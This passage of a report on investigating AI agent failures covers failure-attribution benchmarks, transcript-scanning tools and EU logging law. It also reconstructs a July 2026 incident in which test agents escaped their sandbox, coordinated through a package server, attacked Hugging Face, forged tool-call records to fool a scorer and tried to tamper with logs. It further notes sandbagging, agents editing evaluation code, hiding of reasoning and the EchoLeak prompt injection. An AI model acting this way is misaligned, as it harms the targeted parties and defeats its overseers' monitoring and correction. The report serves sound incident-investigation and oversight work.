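| The account number came from the email | It appears in no earlier tool result except the email | Very high |
| Somebody other than the supplier sent the email | The supplier's denial and the mail server's records | High |
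| The failed lookup made the wrong payment much more likely | 14 of 20 replays compared with 1 of 20 | High, for this version of the model |
| The model took the email for a genuine change of bank details | Its written reasoning, if the log includes it | Low to moderate |
| The bookkeeper knew that the account had changed | None in the log | Undecided until someone asks her |

Ezell and colleagues point out that investigators may need the same model version and settings to replay an incident, and a provider may have withdrawn that version. Even with both, the model's output varies by chance, so one replay proves little. If none of 20 unchanged replays goes wrong, the original payment may have been a rare accident, or the reconstruction may be missing something that mattered.

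### Why the step where an error appears may not be its cause

Researchers who automate this work usually look for the "decisive error". Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it as the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run:

i* = min { i : the run succeeds if step i is corrected }

In the invented case, paying the right account at 09:06 would have made the run succeed, and spelling the name correctly at 09:03 very probably would have too. The misspelled lookup came earlier, so it is the decisive error, even though the failure became visible at the payment.

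A long run can contain many steps that look wrong. Some only pass on an earlier mistake, as when an agent correctly adds up figures that another agent copied wrongly. Others are real mistakes that the agent later corrected, so they had no effect on the outcome. An agent may also repeat a failing action until it runs out of time, which leaves investigators no single wrong result to trace.

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, works backwards from the visible failure to find which steps supplied the information that led to it. A language model then goes through those steps in order and labels where a mistake enters, spreads or disappears. A separate search looks for unproductive loops. EMFA narrows the results to at most four candidate causes, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

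EMFA does not run the repaired versions, and neither did the experts who labelled the benchmark used to test it. EMFA's score therefore measures agreement with expert opinion about what would have happened. That opinion can be wrong, as the investigator's could have been in the example without the 20 replays.

The definition also leaves out what people failed to do. A gate that compared account numbers with the supplier file would have stopped every wrong payment in the replays, but the firm never built one. No step in the trace records that decision, so a program that must output an agent and a step cannot identify it.

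### How well programs find the decisive step

The usual measures are agent-level accuracy (the share of failed runs in which a program names the right agent) and step-level accuracy (the share in which it names the exact decisive step). Some tests also accept near misses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) counts an answer as correct "with tolerance" if it lies within a fixed number of steps of the right one. With a tolerance of one, for example, an answer of step 13 counts as correct when the decisive step is 12.

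Much of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three initial methods found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would have found it in about 14.4%, based on the scores Liao and colleagues give for guessing on each of the benchmark's two parts. TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, consists of real traces in which people marked the errors, and the first models tested on it also did poorly.

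Results on Who&When have since improved. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models which step was at fault. The table shows step-level accuracy on the benchmark's automatically generated logs and on its hand-crafted logs, which tend to be longer.

| Method | Generated logs | Hand-crafted logs |
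|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |

So a plain question to a 2026 model did about as well as an elaborate method built on GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues' percentages correspond to 63 generated and 28 hand-crafted logs, about half of each set. Opus 4.8's 39.3% would be 11 logs out of 28, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 58%. Liao and colleagues present EMFA's result on the hand-crafted logs as a new state of the art, but it beats the previous best method by two logs out of 58. *StepFinder* (2026) also claims to beat methods based on language models on this benchmark, but Liao and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

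Accuracy tends to be lower on long software tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 34.1% across seven datasets, compared with 25.7% for asking the same model directly. On SWE-Bench Pro, where runs averaged 120 steps, it found the critical step in 24.4% of cases.

The evidence on TRAIL conflicts. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that a method that examines each part of a trace with a separate, short question located errors with 82% accuracy in information-retrieval traces and 86% in programming traces. When the method also had to name the type of error, accuracy was 62% and 64%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o judge came within two steps of the marked error in 18% of 143 traces and never identified the exact step. Guesses based only on position were right in 10% of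 the information-retrieval traces and 3% of the programming traces. The low result does not refute the high one, because GPT-4o is an old model and the two tests score answers differently, but it is a reason to compare any such method with a trivial guess.

These programs are most useful to an investigator for deciding where to look first. A program that identifies the right step a third to half of the time can suggest steps to test by replay, but its answer should not go into the findings untested. Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step, and Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of Zheng and colleagues' hand-crafted logs. That would help a firm with several agents decide which agent's log to read first.

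### Searching many transcripts

Once the firm understands the wrong payment, it will want to know whether the same thing has happened before. At 200 invoices a month, a year's work produces 2,400 transcripts. A program can compare every account number with the supplier file, but it cannot easily find the runs in which the agent treated a suspicious email as genuine but happened not to pay.

Several tools use language models for such searches, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 did. Two examples are Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout, an open-source library that works with logs from Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The user writes a question and detailed criteria for answering it, and a model applies them to each transcript.

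Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the process with Inspect Scout in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They suspected that models were doing badly on a cybersecurity test because the models refused to attempt parts of it. A keyword search for terms such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals that were worded differently. They then had a model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, and compared its answers with a researcher's labels on 400 samples. The model's category matched the researcher's in 99.0% of them. When the categories were reduced to refusal or no refusal, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of refusals found, was 0.998 out of 1.

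That is close to a best-case result, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise, one researcher wrote the labels, and the team refined a category after reviewing the results. The paper also says that it validated GPT-5 but attributes the figures to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced the score. Dubois and colleagues warn that scanners sometimes report content not in the transcript, and they recommend making the model cite the passage it relies on. People should also read a sample of the transcripts that the model did not flag, to find what it misses.

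A harder question produced more errors. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, used Docent to look for faulty tasks among the 50 in the airline part of τ-bench. They judged 25 of them faulty, for example because the answer key contradicted the airline's written policy. Compared with that judgement, the two models they used performed as follows:

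| Model | Tasks flagged | Share of flags that were right | Share of faulty tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The researchers had seen a set of automated results before they checked the tasks by hand, which may have made the models look better. But people also disagreed with each other. A team at Amazon that had examined the same 50 tasks reached the same verdict as Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 40. For a question like this, a model's flags are useful for choosing what a person should read.

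Removing the faulty tasks found in the search raised the average share of tasks that an agent would complete in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. By those figures, the agents had reliably completed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues also collected cases from other evaluators in which the final score gave a false picture:

- Web agents that were supposed to research an answer found the benchmark's own data on Hugging Face and copied the answer from it.
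- Programming agents read the future repair of a bug in the project's version history.
- Agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.
- Agents failed cybersecurity tasks because Python packages were missing, and installing them raised performance by 10%.
- Customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that better tests could prevent some of these problems, but argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The cases support their argument, since in most of them the designers learned of the shortcut only because somebody read the logs.

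### What written reasoning can show about motive

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the transcript in the invented case contained "The supplier isn't in the file, so I'll use the details in the email", that would support the view that the email misled the model. A line such as "The user wants everything paid today" would instead suggest an excessive drive to finish tasks.

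A model's written reasoning can reveal things that its actions do not. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues collected, OpenAI's o3 reasoned during a test that a good result would count against it and that it should answer wrongly on purpose. In another run, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its answers would look the same as those of a model that never had the idea. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the software tests.

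The absence of such a passage is much weaker evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite 2023 research finding that a model's stated reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind its answer. They also cite a 2025 OpenAI study, which found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to hide them while still cheating. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer trained against suspicious reasoning, and few outsiders can find that out. Some products, such as Codex, also give the harness only a summary of the reasoning.

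These findings concern models from 2025 and earlier, and the reasoning of newer models may be more or less faithful. Zheng and colleagues found some evidence in 2026 that a model's text can leave out information it holds internally, though only for small open-weight models. When they asked Qwen 2.5 7B which step had caused a failure, it was right at most 14.3% of the time on the generated logs. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations was right 47.6% of the time, but it was trained on labelled logs and may partly have learned where in a run the decisive step usually falls. The experiment concerned mistakes by other agents, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would disclose its own aims.

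Written reasoning is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses. If the transcript mentions urgency, the investigator can remove the word "urgent" from the email and replay the run several times. If the agent still pays the wrong account just as often, urgency probably had little effect on the error.

### When only the text survives

Sometimes there is no log to read. Suppose several agents write a report together, someone pastes it into an email, and the firm deletes the run's logs before anyone notices an error in the report. To prepare for such cases, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each agent's text as the agent writes it, a method called implicit execution tracing.

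Each agent has a secret key. Whenever its model chooses a token, the software uses the key to make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. Over a long enough passage, this leaves a statistical pattern. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text, scores the words inside it against each key, and looks for places where the best match changes from one agent's key to another's.

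In texts written by four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models without the keys assigned less than a third correctly. The marks did not measurably reduce the model's accuracy on two sets of arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

Finding the agent at fault is much harder than finding out who wrote a passage. Nian and colleagues took logs from Who&When, removed the agents' names, and had a model name the agent responsible for each failure. They tried three ways of presenting the log:

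| How the model reads the log | Marked text, names present | Names removed, no marks | Names removed, marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.2% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 33.1% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| By repeated halving | 42.7% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

The marks clearly help, but comparing the result with zero overstates how much, because a model can hardly name an agent whose name has been removed from the log. Choosing at random among the known agents is a fairer comparison. Liao and colleagues report that this scores 29.1% on the generated logs and 12.0% on the hand-crafted ones, or about 24% across the whole benchmark. If Nian and colleagues used the two kinds of log in the same proportions as the full benchmark, an investigator with a list of the agents could have done about as well by guessing as the model did with the marks.

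The method also requires every agent to embed the pattern as it writes. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and Nian and colleagues do not address deliberate removal or forgery. The method would help little with the invented payment, because the model cannot vary the tokens in an account number to hide a mark. A log is far better evidence for a firm that can keep one.

### From cause to responsibility

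The forged email, the failed lookup, and the umlaut in the supplier's name all contributed to the wrong payment, although in one replay the agent made it even when the lookup succeeded. Nobody would hold the supplier responsible for the loss just because its name has an umlaut, since responsibility also depends on facts such as who could have prevented the loss, what they knew, and what they had promised to do.

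Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for sorting the causes, which borrows from the investigation of accidents in fields such as aviation. It has three groups:

- **System factors** come from how people built the agent: its training data, the methods that trained it, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion: the task, the tools and the information available. The forged email is one, and so is a lookup tool that cannot match "Muller" to "Müller".
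- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for an agent's behaviour and do not assume that it has a human-like mind.

The groups overlap, and one incident usually involves all three. Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. The software around the model failed to filter the email or the reply, which is a system factor, and the email itself was part of the context. It is less clear what error the model made. It may have treated the attacker's commands as the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning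 and Microsoft's records of its defences to tell which happened, and the public advisories contain none of these.

The evidence is usually spread among several parties. The developer knows how it trained the model and what it changed between versions. The deployer, the organisation that put the agent into use, has the logs and settings. The user knows which accounts and permissions the agent received. Incident databases built from news reports contain little of this information, so they are much more useful for counting incidents than for explaining them.

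The framework stops at causes and does not say who should answer for them. For the invented payment, an investigator could take each party in turn and ask what it controlled:

| Party | What it controlled | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper, as user | The approval | Her screen showed the new account number and she did not query it |
| The firm, as deployer | The harness and its gates | It had a rule about account numbers but built nothing to enforce it |
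| The model's developer | The model's training and documentation | It knew that the model tended to trust such emails and did not warn customers |
| The maker of the lookup tool | How the tool matches names | Its documentation promised to find alternative spellings |

The forger is to blame for the fraud whatever the answers are, but the firm may never find him. The other parties' shares of responsibility need not match how much each contributed to the loss. The model's misspelling came earliest in the run, but a model cannot repay €1,840, so the question is how much responsibility falls on the people who built it and the people who relied on it. The strongest point against the firm may be that it did nothing at 09:06, when it could have blocked the payment by comparing two numbers. Contracts and the law will determine how much each party pays.

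The bookkeeper's responsibility depends on what her screen showed, which the log does not record. If it showed only the supplier's name and the amount, she approved the invoice without seeing where the money would go, and the firm could hardly blame her for the account number.

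## How logs were used to investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

When agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, they left far more text than any team could read. Investigators had to work out what happened, in what order, who did it and why. These were the same questions as in the invented payment example, where the records were four lines of log and a bank statement.

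### The incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was an internal research model that it never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities.

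Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass, and discovered that they could leave messages for each other on Artifactory, the server from which they installed software packages. They also used it to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on Artifactory, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands in Hugging Face's production systems, obtained some of its credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

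### The warnings and what people did about them

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The table follows OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that used Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
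| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents made Artifactory unavailable, and responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool raised an alert about unusual requests linked to Artifactory | OpenAI investigated and stopped the ExploitGym runs |
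| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

Monitoring produced an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. The people who responded correctly identified the message board but let the run continue. When Artifactory failed a week after the alert, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that agents were communicating or understand why it mattered, so the rebuild closed the specific holes that agents had used and the tests started again.

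OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed, in which models read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the claim is made in hindsight, and an alert would not necessarily have stopped the incident. A more relevant change is that staff must now pause the activity that triggered a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

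Neither company could have identified the attacker as quickly from its own records. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved, but at first had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face. The credentials linked the two incidents, because when OpenAI reported them on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where the agents had stored files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this exchange as the way OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

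### The terms of the independent investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices over three visits. METR took no payment, though OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

The agreement limited them to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July:

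1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the main actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree on how to describe. They stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Some of the noted removals are substantial, such as part of the explanation of how OpenAI trained and used the internal model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations of the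 agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100.

Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

They also could not replay the incident with the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They therefore could not test rival causes by replay, as in the invented payment case, for about 95% of the agents involved.

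### Tracing a message to its author

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of some 6,000 files that agents had split up to post. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' full written reasoning.

A message alone shows little about why an agent sent it, so the investigators had a language model search the transcripts for the tool call that created each message they wanted to trace. The sending agent's transcript showed what the agent had read and reasoned beforehand, and a second search could find the agents that read the message afterwards.

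This let investigators trace responsibility from one agent to another. On 9 July, the agent that had created the main board found a dataset on Hugging Face that it could not open, and asked the others for credentials. The next morning, an agent calling itself 38148c found credentials that users had exposed online and posted them. Its reasoning contains the line "Need immediately report to MARB", so it had probably taken the assignment from an agent named MARB051. A day later, 38148c found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server, and MARB051 then set up a place on the board to organise the attack. The only instructions people gave in this chain were to solve the ExploitGym tasks by the intended method.

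### How complete the transcripts were

The first transcripts gave a much less complete picture. OpenAI had selected this set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and found the senders of only three of those 15. A more detailed search by OpenAI found the senders of six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

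For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board, which produced 1,196. Most were new to the investigators, who then drew another 100 messages:

- For 93 messages, they found the exact tool call that wrote the message.
- For six, they found the likely author but not the call. (The table in the appendix lists seven of these, so its rows add up to 101.)
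- For one, they found neither.

The first figure estimates how much of the agents' messaging the transcripts actually recorded. With p = 0.93, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval for a proportion is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.86 to 0.97

The transcripts therefore probably recorded between 86% and 97% of the messages on the board, which fits the investigators' estimate of a bit over 90%. With the six included, 99 of the 100 sampled messages probably had an author in the dataset, with an interval from about 95% to almost 100%. Wijk and colleagues put this share at "well over 95%", which is a reasonable reading of 99 out of 100, although the sample doesn't rule out a share close to 95%.

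Both figures apply only to messages on this board, because the sample left out the files and anything agents sent elsewhere. The later search for transcripts returned only those that mentioned the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be in the dataset only if it was among the roughly 285 that OpenAI had selected first. Agents also used other channels, including other parts of Artifactory, external file-sharing services and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory, but the investigators did not check that figure carefully. If it was exactly 95%, the transcripts recorded the writing of about 88% (0.95 × 0.93) of the unauthorised communications through Artifactory.

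### Why action times had to be reconstructed

OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover all the timestamps with the time and computing power available. The order of events within a single transcript was still clear, but the investigators needed a common clock to compare events across hundreds of transcripts, for example to see which agent joined the attack first.

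Investigators estimated when each step happened from moments when an agent learned the real time, for example by running the `date` command or receiving a dated reply from a website. They spaced the steps between two such moments evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:20 at step 240, step 210 would get 10:05. This assumes that every step takes equally long. If one of the first ten steps had taken 15 minutes and the others had split the remaining five minutes evenly, the true time of step 210 would be about 10:16.

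To test the method, they repeatedly hid one known time and estimated it from the others. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. The known times tend to occur close together, so the trials are weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without known times. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were off by at most a few minutes.

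The two reports give similar times for three events. Wijk and colleagues put the posting of the credentials at around 09:40 on 10 July (OpenAI gives 09:41), the first reading of files from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 on 11 July (04:38), and the first command run there at around 16:00 (16:07). This agreement is reassuring, but the timelines are not fully independent, because the investigators relied on the companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack.

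A timestamp on every entry, the first of the twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues recommend, would have made all of this unnecessary.

### Gaps and false entries

Most of the transcripts were incomplete. The agents' containers sometimes reset, which deleted the recent part of the transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state. One agent found messages from itself on the board and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Using a separate method, the investigators estimated that resets had removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts stopped early for unknown reasons.

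A larger gap in the records is why the attack ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably stopped them, but could not establish what it was. The records therefore don't show how far the agents would have gone.

The copy of the message board has a different weakness. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to the system that held the board. OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day, so the agents could have edited or deleted messages first. The investigators saw some earlier attempts to do this, all of which failed. They thought later changes were unlikely but could not check, because they had no transcripts from 19 July. If OpenAI had given an outsider a hash of the board on 13 July, the investigators could have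 tested whether the messages posted by then had changed.

About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of tool calls, all of which appear to have been small tests. The agents said they wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read the transcripts, but OpenAI had not set one up. The investigators learned of the false records only on their third visit, when they had the larger dataset, and they acknowledge that they could have missed more skilful changes.

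OpenAI built the model, ran the harness and supplied the transcripts, so comparing them with the model provider's copy, as described earlier, would have been little help. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

### A suspect model as analyst

Reading the 1,300 transcripts would have taken one person about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, even at an average of one million tokens each, and many were several times longer. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the incident had run on.

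These analysts made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst to review this did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have made the proposal sound too alarming, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

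Wijk and colleagues found no specific case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed one. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand but had no time to read much of the output from several of the searches.

The report's headline figure of about 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of what each agent did. Such counts can depend heavily on the criterion. The investigators report that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. Having a second model from another company classify a sample would have been a useful check, although it could have made some of the same mistakes.

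Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and says the analysis took hours when it would usually take days. Organisations that expect to investigate their agents should test beforehand whether their chosen model will analyse real attack commands.

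### Three accounts of the same attack

Hugging Face published a fuller technical timeline on 27 July. According to its summary, which Skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs on a code sandbox. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts. The count reached 7,677 on 11 July, which was also the message board's busiest day.

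| Account | Main evidence | What it could establish alone | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The attacker's recovered actions and its own systems | What the attacker did to Hugging Face, and when | Which company's model was responsible, or what the agents told each other |
| OpenAI | Its alerts, servers, transcripts and staff | When the warnings came, what staff decided, and what happened in training and after 13 July | That an account of its own conduct was complete |
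| Wijk and colleagues | The message board and the transcripts | How the agents coordinated and what reasons they wrote down | Anything outside the agreed questions, or that OpenAI had supplied every relevant record |

The accounts differ on motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's inference that the agent wanted to cheat and believed Hugging Face might host the test's solutions. OpenAI likewise describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

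The independent account is better supported on this point. Within hours of founding the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. They held back because they expected the scorer to disqualify a flag obtained that way. Hugging Face could not have known this from what the attacker did on its servers. The agents' written reasoning is consistent with this explanation, and the board separately shows that they already had the method. Some agents may still have been looking for solutions, since hundreds of agents need not have shared one motive.

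The accounts of the false records also conflict. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered records in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors read a different copy. The investigators could not ask about this because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. This is probably the most important disagreement to resolve for anyone who relies on such monitors.

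A smaller difference is in the number of credentials that 38148c posted on 10 July. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. They may have counted at different times.

Other companies' records support parts of the account. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that JFrog, which makes Artifactory, published a release listing eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The list is good evidence that the server had exploitable flaws, but it doesn't show when OpenAI's agents used them.

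### What no independent review covered

The agreement with METR and Redwood did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. As a result, no independent group has published an examination of why staff let the run continue on 27 June, or whether the tests should have resumed on 7 July. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

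The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents attacked other targets unconnected with Hugging Face. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued until 19 July, six days after the agreed period ended.

The agreed period began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the Artifactory server on 6 July. OpenAI told them that the replacement had erased the earlier messages, but OpenAI's own report says that it preserved the old server's storage, so some of those messages may still exist. Proposals to give investigators wider access would matter most for records like these.

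### Later findings

By mid-November 2026, California had brought a civil suit against OpenAI. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues the attack was foreseeable. He says OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment without adequate supervision, and misled the public about it.

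In July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, says the company has since confirmed access to five customer datasets. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki that nothing critical had been stolen. Both reports can be true, depending on what Wolf counts as critical.

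The most serious new allegation in the lawsuit, as reported by SGGP, is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. If both numbers count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of them. METR and Redwood could not check this allegation through the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI.

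## Legal duties to keep logs and open them to outsiders

METR and Redwood could read OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI let them. A European Union law will require some companies to keep logs and show them to authorities, but it covers only certain uses of AI, and its logging duties do not start until December 2027. American state measures mostly concern the developers of the largest models or the people who audit them. Most other arrangements are voluntary.

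### What the EU will require of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text.

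Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, sets a different period.

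Six months is short compared with the ten years for which a provider must keep its technical documentation. If someone complains eight months after an agent made a decision, the documentation can show how the provider designed the agent, but the log of that decision may have been deleted.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incidents happened. The Act's definition includes deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a probable link to its system, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the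 authorities.

The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This should stop a provider from quietly replacing the model before anyone has tried to reproduce the failure.

None of the logging duties applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the rules were delayed because the technical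 standards and the national authorities were not ready in time.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Annex III list, which includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of certain products. The amendment narrows the second condition so that a system that only automates work or makes it more convenient is not a safety component, even inside a regulated product.

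The logging duties would not cover the invented invoice agent, even after 2027, because paying suppliers is not a listed use. Coverage has little to do with how much damage an agent could do. The duties would normally cover an agent that only ranks job applications but may not cover one that can empty the firm's bank account.

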